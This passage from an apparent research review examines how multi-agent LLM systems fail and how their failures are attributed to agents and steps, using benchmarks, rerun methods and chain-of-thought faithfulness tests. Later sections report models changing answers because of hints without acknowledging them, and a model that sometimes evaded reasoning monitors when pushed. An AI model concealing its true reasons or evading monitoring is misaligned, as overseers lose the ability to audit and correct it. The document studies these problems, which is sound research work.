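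Better evidence that design matters comes from runs in which ChatDev and MetaGPT used the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 100 programming tasks. ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT's in 3. However, MetaGPT ended too early in 47 runs and ChatDev in 1. The model mattered too. Across both systems, runs averaged 6.9 labels with the small CodeLlama model and 2.5 with the larger Qwen model.

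### How much comes from interaction

A badly designed multi-agent system may fail for reasons other than how its agents interact. A lone agent can also repeat a step, ignore an instruction or stop too soon. To find out whether interaction makes these faults more common, researchers would have to run a single agent on the same tasks and label its traces in the same way. MAST has no such control, although Cemri and colleagues had a suitable agent available, since they built one of their teams by adapting a single ReAct agent that came with the AppWorld benchmark.

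Without a control, the definitions give only rough limits. Two modes, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent and together make up 2.75% of the labels. The whole middle group, plus cases of agents stepping outside their roles, makes up about 34%.

The labels don't narrow this range much. In one HyperAgent run, the agent that searches the code found the cause of a bug and wrote a fix, but it told the planner only where the code was. The catalogue classes this as the agent acting against its own reasoning. In another run, the same kind of agent thought of a solution and didn't pass it on, and the catalogue classes that as withholding information. If many of the 13.2% are like the first case, failures of communication are more common than they look.

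Other labels in the middle group seem to have little to do with misalignment between agents. One problem asked how many people a concert-goer had said were in the audience. She had said 48, but the AG2 assistant calculated how far she had overstated the number and answered 8. The label for this run is drifting off the task, but a model working alone could easily misread the question in the same way. In the ribbon example, the other participant sent the same reply each time, which suggests it was a fixed program rather than a second agent.

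Even an exact share would not count the faults that interaction prevents. Kim and colleagues, for example, found contradictions and omissions less often where agents checked each other.

Some later evidence suggests that much of MAST applies to single agents. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) gave the list to SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software, to check its own recent steps for these faults. Using GPT-5, it solved 34 of 50 tasks with the list, 30 when it reviewed its steps without a list, and 25 with no prompted review. This was only a single run, but the improvement would be surprising if MAST mostly described trouble between agents.

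### Failures in debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), examines communication between agents more directly. The researchers used open models to run 7,300 debates on medical, financial, ethical, coding and other questions. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the catalogue covers the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

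The researchers chose six broad headings in advance. A language model summarised each failed debate and suggested tags for what had gone wrong. Further rounds of sorting grouped the tags into 24 types, some with subtypes. To check the list, people described the faults in 200 debates before seeing it, and 93.4% of those faults fitted one of its detailed labels.

Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and faulty agreement or decision-making in 83.4%. The first figure is less striking than it seems, because a debate that ends wrongly after several rounds has almost by definition failed to recover. A more useful comparison is with 500 successful debates, where a model that didn't know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2%.

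| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persisting with a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Ordinary mistakes were as common in debates that succeeded as in those that failed, but the debates differed in whether the agents settled on those mistakes. This supports the idea that counting individual errors would miss something that happens between agents. However, it is easier to judge that agents agreed "too early" when they agreed on a wrong answer.

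Pitre and colleagues' counts show that debate helped overall, although they stress how often agents protect a wrong majority. The first-round majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. Debate corrected a wrong majority in 20.7% of cases and overturned a right one in 3.6%. The effect depended heavily on the subject, with the share of correct answers rising from 7.2% to 63.0% on medical questions but falling from 70.5% to 61.5% on ethical ones. Agents that initially held a correct minority view lost the argument more than twice as often as they won it. Some of the overall gain might have come from answering a second time rather than from debate, and these counts can't separate the two.

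On questions that needed facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference, and neither did giving them explicit roles. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. These findings concern debate, and Pitre and colleagues caution that agents that share files, write software or rely heavily on tools may fail in other ways.

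### Faults in runs that succeed

A correct result can hide a fault that will matter later. Suppose the evidence agent misreads the kitchen leak's discovery date as 5 March instead of 3 March. The homeowner reported it on 10 March, within her 14-day limit, so the insurer still pays. The same two-day error would lead the insurer to wrongly approve a claim reported 16 days after discovery.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, define implicit failures as errors inside a run that didn't individually determine its outcome. In 1,828 traces, they found at least one such failure in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The sample had only 258 successful runs. It also reused 1,048 traces from MAST, so the results don't independently confirm the earlier catalogue.

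A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the faults. Two people checked 45 traces, and both accepted 64 of the 73 faults they reviewed. They also found 21 faults that the model had missed, but both people noticed only five of these. People and models seem to agree fairly well that a reported fault is real, but much less well on what a complete list would contain.

The most common faults were failed tool calls (24.5%) and actions that didn't suit the situation (23.0%). Huang and colleagues also recorded what happened after each of the 1,930 faults that remained once they set aside trivial cases. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 55% of cases, an orchestrator stepped in for 15%, and another worker repaired it in 2%. The other 28% went unaddressed. Some of these systems have only two participants, which limits how often another worker could help, but the figures are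 still a reason not to assume that agents will catch each other's mistakes.

To see whether the faults mattered, the researchers resumed failed runs from the faulty step, once with the step unchanged and once with a correction. On general knowledge questions, 1.0% of MetaGPT's failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged and 47.2% with the correction. On one set of maths problems, 42.1% of AG2's failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged, and the correction added no clear benefit. The correction also did not clearly help two systems that did research on the web.

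The large gains are hard to reconcile with the definition of an implicit failure. If correcting one step makes nearly half of the failed runs succeed, many of those steps may have been decisive after all. Or Gemini, which wrote the corrections, may have gone beyond removing the fault and supplied better reasoning than the team could. Finding the step that caused a particular failure is harder than listing everything that went wrong.

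### One list or one for each system

The systems in MAST tend to fail in different ways. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. An operator who relies on each failure type's average share across systems could therefore fix the wrong problem in her own.

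The later paper by Cemri and colleagues argues that no list written in advance can be complete. A general list won't include faults such as a programming agent picking a quick approximate strategy when the problem needs an exact one, or a science agent producing calculations that are consistent but break a law of physics. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to read a system's traces and produce a list of faults for that system. It sorts the faults by what a developer would have to change: the software around the agents, the role of one agent, or the knowledge the task requires.

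Four language models then label fresh traces with the new list, and the method revises the list until the models agree well enough. Their agreement shows that the list can be applied consistently, but the list could still be wrong. To check it against outside judgements, the researchers used 117 traces that experts had already labelled with 20 categories written for the purpose. Models using the AdaMAST list matched the experts' broad judgements with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when the same models used the experts' own categories.

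The fault lists for six kinds of task had an average overlap of 0.14, measured as the number of faults two lists share divided by the number of different faults across both. Two lists of 20 with that overlap would share about five. Some of the difference between lists may come from wording, since a model can name the same fault differently on two occasions. Reducing each list to a fixed set of general problems, such as getting stuck in a loop or running out of room for text, raised the overlap to 0.50. Faults tied to particular roles appeared only where the system had distinct roles or phases of work. They made up 13 of the 25 faults listed for a competitive programming team, and a simpler system that solved maths problems had none.

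In practice, the general list did nearly as well in several tests, even though older models had produced most of its evidence.

| Test | Without a list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent repairing software, 50 tasks | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Code repairing software, 150 sessions | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Automated redesign of a maths system, 655 problems | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

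The two lists differ by only one task on SWE-agent. However, the tailored list did better in all three tests, and the maths test was large enough for a gap of 2.4 points to be meaningful. That test still compares only one redesign of each kind. A sensible approach would be to start with the shared problems and add the faults found in a system's own traces.

That requires access to the traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues also tried Manus, a commercial agent product, which completed 60% of their programming tasks. They couldn't label its failures because the company didn't release full traces. The insurer would have the same problem with a fraud agent it bought from another company.

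## Tests of finding the agent and step at fault

To explain a refused claim, a developer needs to know which agent caused the refusal and at which step, which a catalogue of common failures does not show. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify the agent and step from the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One supplied 58 of the logs, and the other 126 logs came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, one for each task. The tasks were real-world questions from two public benchmarks.

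Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each log. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, an average of about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's work.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Let $\tau$ be the recorded run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone corrects what agent $i$ did at step $t$. The mistake is decisive when

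$$Z(\tau)-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=1,$$

which happens only if the original run fails and the corrected one succeeds. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one is the answer. Every step before $t$ stays as it was, and the steps after $t$ may change.

The paper is less clear about how the later actions may change, describing them as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that the later mistakes disappear too, correcting the first serious mistake would rescue almost any run. If the agents instead carry on from the corrected step, they may still make those later mistakes. In the earlier example, the policy agent and the evidence agent both quoted an outdated deadline. The first of their reports is decisive on the first reading, but neither is on the second, because the other report would still cause a refusal.

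The experts chose their labels by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. Under their guidelines, they first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, with permission to "allow for some subjectivity", and then chose one of that agent's steps. They had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. These guidelines differ from the formula because the most serious mistake isn't necessarily the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

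### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the whole-log method, the model reads everything at once and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one entry at a time and stops at the first entry that seems to contain a harmful error. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains. A log of 130 steps takes up to eight rounds, and the model can't go back if it chooses the wrong half.

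The table averages two conditions, one in which the model also had the correct answer to the task and one in which it didn't.

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
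| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of log, the whole-log method was best at finding the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at finding the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing does fairly well on CaptainAgent's logs because they have at most ten steps. When the three methods weren't given the correct answer to the task, they all did worse than random guessing at finding the step in these logs.

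Reading the whole log probably helps the model identify the agent at fault because it can compare what each agent did. Finding the step takes closer attention to detail, but on long logs the step-by-step method is likely to stop at a wrongly flagged step before it reaches the mistake. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 14% chance of reaching a mistake at step 40 after 39 sound steps. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

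Combining the methods helped somewhat. The whole-log method first chose the agent, and the step-by-step method then searched only that agent's steps. This raised the step score on Magentic-One's logs to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for the whole-log method alone.

A developer may only need to know roughly where the mistake is. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five of the labelled one 43.1% of the time. In a hundred-step log, she would then have eleven steps to read, but the mistake would be outside them more than half the time.

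The methods were more accurate across many cases than on single cases. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One, and two of the three got the top two agents right. This could help a developer choose which agent to improve first, but it would not help the homeowner find out why the insurer refused her claim. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one system with four candidate agents.

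### When failure became inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the step at fault differently. They look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ \text{every feasible continuation of steps }1,\dots,t\text{ fails}\}.$$

An early mistake is not treated as the step at fault if a later agent had the job of catching it and could still have done so. The agent at fault is then the one that missed the last chance to recover.

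Suppose the insurer adds a checking agent whose verdict the orchestrator has to follow. The homeowner found her leak on 3 March and reported it on 10 March, well within the 14 days.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Requests the date on which she found the leak |
| 2 | Evidence agent | Misreads 3 March as 3 February |
| 3 | Policy agent | Calculates that she waited 35 days, which is too long |
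| 4 | Checking agent | Approves this without comparing the dates with the claims database, as its instructions require |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Refuses the claim |

Under the Who&When definition, the evidence agent is at fault at step 2. With the right date, the policy agent would have counted seven days and the insurer would have paid. Correcting step 4 would also have led the insurer to pay, but step 2 came first. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is at fault at step 4, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent approved the wrong date. A method that identifies the evidence agent would therefore be marked correct under the Who&When definition but incorrect under Chen and colleagues'.

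The insurer could prevent this refusal by fixing either agent. Repairing the check would also catch other wrong dates, which is a good reason to look for missed chances to recover. But under this definition, blame for a mistake depends on which safeguards come after it. Without the checking agent, the same misreading at step 2 would immediately make the failure inevitable, and the evidence agent would be responsible.

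Taken literally, "every feasible continuation" is also a very strict test, because an orchestrator might happen to notice a wrong date at the last moment even if that isn't its job. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) counts a step as decisive if the agent can no longer reach the goal after it. The paper reports that replay could verify such a step in only 11.1% of failures, so in most of them the agent could apparently still have recovered until late in the run.

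Chen and colleagues instead relied on experts' judgement of when recovery had stopped being possible. Three experts labelled 220 failures using the complete traces and a shared definition. Even so, their first, independent labels often disagreed about the step. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

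### Newer methods on the same logs

Several methods from 2026 try to trace how one step led to another instead of looking for steps that seem wrong. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model list suspicious steps. The model then draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient to cause the later one. It uses the graph to propose a culprit, then examines the steps that led to the culprit and those that followed from it.

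To compare those steps, the method estimates how much each correction would improve the final answer:

$$\Delta S(\tau_i)=S(\tau_i)-S(\tau_{i-1}).$$

Here $S(\tau_i)$ measures how close the predicted answer would be to the correct one if the first $i$ steps were corrected and the rest stayed unchanged. This differs from the Who&When definition, where later steps can change. In the refused claim, the corrected date at step 2 would come before the policy agent's original statement that the homeowner waited 35 days, and the model would have to guess which of the two decided the outcome.

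*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EMFA, that works backward from the wrong final output. It finds the steps whose information reached that output, then goes through them in order and marks where an error entered, was passed on, changed or disappeared. In the refused claim, the error would enter at step 2, and step 3 would only pass it on. EMFA also searches separately for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful work. Without this search, the step score on CaptainAgent's logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%, so such loops seem to account for many of the failures in those logs.

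The table shows scores on Who&When. ECHO takes a vote among several readings of the log. AgenTracer and GraphTracer train a model specifically for attribution. Some of AgenTracer's training labels come from rerunning systems with steps changed. CHIEF uses a graph of causes.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
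| ECHO | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| GraphTracer | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | Not reported | 24.1% | Not reported | 47.6% |

These scores are much higher than those of the original three methods, but the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on Magentic-One's logs is two logs out of 58. Some of the figures for other methods come from their own papers and may involve different models. Unlike EMFA, DCFA had the correct answer to each task.

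DCFA and EMFA both use a model to judge from the log what would have happened after a correction, without rerunning anything. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), several other recent methods do the same. EMFA also applies fixed rules about responsibility, for example to decide whether the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out is at fault. The labels also rest on experts' judgement, so a method could raise its score by learning how those experts tend to assign blame, without getting better at finding causes.

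A method can also score well by guessing the steps where mistakes usually appear. *Structural Baselines* found that on one part of Who&When, the best result in the original paper was worse than always naming the last step. Some later systems score up to 3.2 times as high as that rule, so their gains can't all come from this shortcut.

### More than one culprit

Failed runs often contain several errors, but Who&When accepts only one of them as the answer. *Structural Baselines* reports that in another collection, TRAIL, 81.1% of 143 traces had more than one labelled error, with an average of about four.

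Wang and colleagues describe a Who&When case in which three agents tried to find the missing character in a small program. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 the assistant made up an answer from these definitions. DCFA estimated that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have reduced the damage without fully solving the problem, so it named step 12, where a correction would help most. Its definition allows this choice when no single correction is enough. A developer who fixed only the assistant would still have a web agent that returns incomplete definitions.

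Other methods allow several answers. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets the model name more than one agent, but tells it to leave out an agent that followed another's faulty instructions unless its own action also contributed. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapts the whole-log method so that the model scores every pair of agent and step, and a developer could see when two steps had nearly equal scores.

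*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognise faulty agents and steps from the surrounding parts of the run. Its definition covers any number of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, but its best-known comparison uses runs with one root fault. On a collection called TracerTraj, ASCon found the agent 81.0% of the time and the step 63.3% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the Who&When scores, and they don't show how well the method handles several faulty agents.

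It is hard to score methods fairly when more than one agent can be at fault. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Aegis, a benchmark that allows for this. A method that labeled every agent faulty tied with GPT-4.1 on a common measure that combines how many of the faulty agents a method finds with how many of the agents it names are actually faulty. It scored 19 points lower than GPT-4.1 when methods had to name exactly the right set of agents.

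Sometimes no agent made a mistake, as when one agent ordered games consoles while another raised their price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation and argues that responsibility can then belong only to the group of agents. A benchmark that requires every failure to be labelled with one agent and one step will label such cases incorrectly.

### What the logs leave out

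The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but omit the instructions and the exact part of the conversation that it received. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 failures and concluded that, for at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure from such a log.

The refused airline refund shows why. An output-only log would contain the fare agent's message, "This fare is non-refundable." The message would be the same whether the search failed to return the passage about illness or the fare agent received the passage and left it out. To tell which was at fault, the developer has to see what the fare agent received.

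Chen and colleagues hid parts of their own complete traces to measure the effect. Their best method for reading a recorded trace lets an agent inspect individual steps as needed.

| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without information about the agents and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

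The failures, labels and model stayed the same, so the missing information caused the drop. The drop was much larger for finding the step than for finding the agent. Missing information would also make a graph of dependencies less reliable, because a model can't reliably judge whether one agent relied on another's message if the log doesn't show that the message arrived.

Chen and colleagues accept that testing with output-only logs can be suitable for agents whose inputs a developer can't see, such as one bought from another firm. But better records won't solve the whole problem, because this method still missed the decisive step about 70% of the time with complete records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* nevertheless treats the difficulty of finding that step in a complete record as a record-keeping problem.

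Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The method found the labelled step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 8% when it was in the first. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until a later search fails, and by then there are many other steps to suspect.

### Rerunning with one step changed

A developer can test a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the steps after it. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes DoVer, which edits a message or a plan. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which keeps the conversation fixed up to one decision, samples different messages from one agent and compares what follows. The earlier steps need to stay the same because they may drift if a method regenerates the whole run, and a different result could then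 come from the drift instead of the developer's change.

Chen and colleagues added reruns to their own method. The revised method picks up to three suspected steps, reruns the system up to each one, and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. It checks only the next three steps, because random variation and unreliable tools make the effect hard to see over a longer run. The step score rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the method found the faulty step in about seven more of the 220 failures. An improvement over three steps doesn't prove that the whole run would have succeeded. The changed input may also have helped the agent in ways other than removing its mistake.

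Randomness creates another problem even when the rerun continues to the end. An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by comparing each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and then continues as before. Let $s(a)$ be the share of reruns that succeed when the agent takes action $a$ at the chosen step. If $a_t$ is the original action and $a'$ is the replacement, the score is

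$$s(a')-s(a_t).$$

They used five reruns for each action. If four of the five corrected runs and one of the five placebo runs succeed, the correction's measured effect is 60 percentage points instead of 80.

A model reads the full record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software discards free-text explanations in that action, so the model can't use them to give the agent a new plan. This scoring also avoids the disagreement about definitions. In the homeowner's claim, correcting the date at step 2 or making the check at step 4 would earn equal credit if both led to payment. The score measures whether a model can find an effective repair, which needn't address the original cause.

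In each task, a single agent worked in a simulated online shop. Software could restore the shop to its exact earlier state and confirm that every recorded observation came out the same. An insurer couldn't easily do that with a live claims database. Of the 78 failures they considered, Canale and Soulis also kept only the 62 in which the placebo succeeded at most 20% of the time. This filter makes the measurements more reliable, but it leaves out failures that depend heavily on luck, which are the hardest to attribute to one step.

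Reruns can also produce labels. Who&When Pro replays successful runs up to a chosen step and inserts a single error there. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro keeps only the cases in which the error turns success into failure. This gives 12,326 labelled failures from 15 agent frameworks, and nobody has to judge afterwards which mistake caused each failure.

Inserted errors can leave traces that ordinary mistakes don't. In the part of Who&When Pro that covers an agent for text games, the steps after the inserted error contain no written reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that picking the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. A method could use this cue to find the error without understanding the failure, but the cue would be useless on a real run.

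### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on Magentic-One's logs with two models built for longer reasoning. Given the whole log, OpenAI's o1 identified the step at fault 10.3% of the time and DeepSeek R1 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. But o1 identified the agent at fault less often than GPT-4o did, 41.4% of the time against 54.3%.

Later models have not improved much on this task when they simply read the log. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found the step at fault in two of Magentic-One's 58 logs with the whole-log method and in 14 with DCFA. How the method organised the evidence made much more difference than replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.

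EMFA scored higher with GPT-4o than with three newer open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o as their standard model, so their instructions may suit it better. On TracerTraj, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the step at fault 32.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 23.3%, both far behind the specially trained ASCon. ASCon's lead may come partly from training on similar data.

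Canale and Soulis provide the best evidence on recent frontier models. Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score of 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points above the placebo. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between any two models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

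Repairing about half of these failures is useful, and the models didn't do it simply by intervening at the last step. Forcing a strong model to do that lowered its score by 17.1 points. But the models had complete records of a single agent in a predictable environment, and any repair that worked counted as a success. The result doesn't establish that they could find the agent at fault in a team with incomplete records.

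Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from noticing it in time. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five at preventing them. It scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to act without knowing they would fail.

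The labels in Who&When limit how well a stronger model can score. If a log doesn't contain enough information to identify the agent or step at fault, or if two experts would reasonably choose different steps, a better model may give a sound answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

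## Tests of whether agents' stated reasons and internal signals explain their choices

When a log doesn't show which agent was at fault, a developer can read what the agents wrote about their own choices. A team may seem easier to explain than a single model because its agents have to tell each other what they found, while a single model can give an answer and leave nothing else to read. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how agents communicate, points out that developers can also use these plain-language messages to audit and debug the system.

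Disagreement between agents can also be informative. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending the same prompt and documents to several models from different makers. Each model answers without seeing the others' answers, and the software keeps every draft. Another agent then compares the drafts, removes unsupported claims and writes the final version. If two models read the homeowner's policy as covering her leak and a third doesn't, the operator learns that the clause may be hard to interpret, which a single model's answer could have hidden.

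Bandara and colleagues tried the design on five kinds of work, from news podcasts to psychiatric diagnosis. The podcast drafts differed partly in style. Llama's were short and structured, OpenAI's were more narrative, and Gemini's put more emphasis on flow. These stylistic differences reveal little about uncertainty. Agreement can mislead too, because models often share mistakes, as they did in the test on Colombian law. The agent that compares the drafts and makes the final decision is also a language model, so an operator who asks why it preferred one draft still has to explain a language model's choice.

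There is better evidence that the messages themselves affect decisions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined cases in which an agent had heard from a peer that disagreed with it, and tested the effect of removing parts of the peer's message. The peer's answer alone moved the agent towards that answer by 0.59 logits (units of log odds), while the peer's reasoning without the answer moved it by 1.31. For an agent that was evenly split, those shifts would raise the chance of adopting the peer's answer from 50% to 64% and 79% respectively. The paper also found that the same text could have a different effect depending on who had supposedly written it, so an investigator needs the author labels on messages as well as their contents.

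But a message can persuade the agent that receives it without being an accurate account of how the sender reached its view.

### Changing an answer with a hint

Researchers can test a model's account of its reasons by planting a cue and checking whether the account mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The usual score is

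$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). They found that hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

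Young repeated the test in 41,832 runs on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful than smaller ones. The table shows the rates for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, with the same reasoning judged in two ways.

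| What the hint said | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

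When the hint is an expert's opinion, the rate is 97% under the keyword rules and 54% when Claude judges the reasoning. The keyword rules accept any reasoning that mentions the professor, even if the model then offers an unrelated argument and chooses the professor's answer. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. This stricter test is closer to what an operator needs, but it relies on a language model's judgement.

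DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young doesn't take the higher score as evidence of improvement, because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

Chance could also affect these rates. Young ran each question once without a hint, and a second run without one might have given a different answer. If 10% of answers would have changed without any hint, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, about a tenth of the answers counted as influenced would have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation instead of relying on single runs.

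Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint in their answers, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they may just have replied briefly. Either way, agents in a team often send each other their conclusions without the reasoning, so an orchestrator could receive a claim with no sign of what prompted it, even if the sender's private reasoning mentioned it.

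Reliance on a hint may be even harder to notice when the hint leads to the right answer. In a test by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An operator who reads the reasoning from successful runs could therefore miss that an agent depended on a leaked answer.

Hint experiments can only detect influences that researchers thought to plant. The homeowner may want to know whether her age or address counted against her, but either could have done so without appearing in the reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. An insurer looking for discrimination would do better to compare its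 decisions on similar claims from different customers than to search its agents' reasoning for prejudice.

### Monitoring the newest models

A model's written reasoning can help an operator catch misconduct even if it is an incomplete account of a decision. If a model writes down a plan to delete records, that is a useful warning even if the model doesn't list everything that influenced the plan. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

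OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

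OpenAI is describing its own model, but it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, so it doesn't show how often Astra would give a false reason for refusing an insurance claim. But it weakens the assumption that better models will explain themselves better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

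### Comparing reasons with actions

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what agents do. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other and five simple programs. Poker is a useful test because players have to act on hidden information and judge their opponents, and software can calculate how good each hand was.

Before each move, an agent wrote a short explanation and filled in a record of its intended action and the beliefs behind it. Two auditors, a set of fixed rules and a language model, then compared the explanation with the move and the state of the game. The researchers called an explanation "rationalized" if it contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that mattered to the decision.

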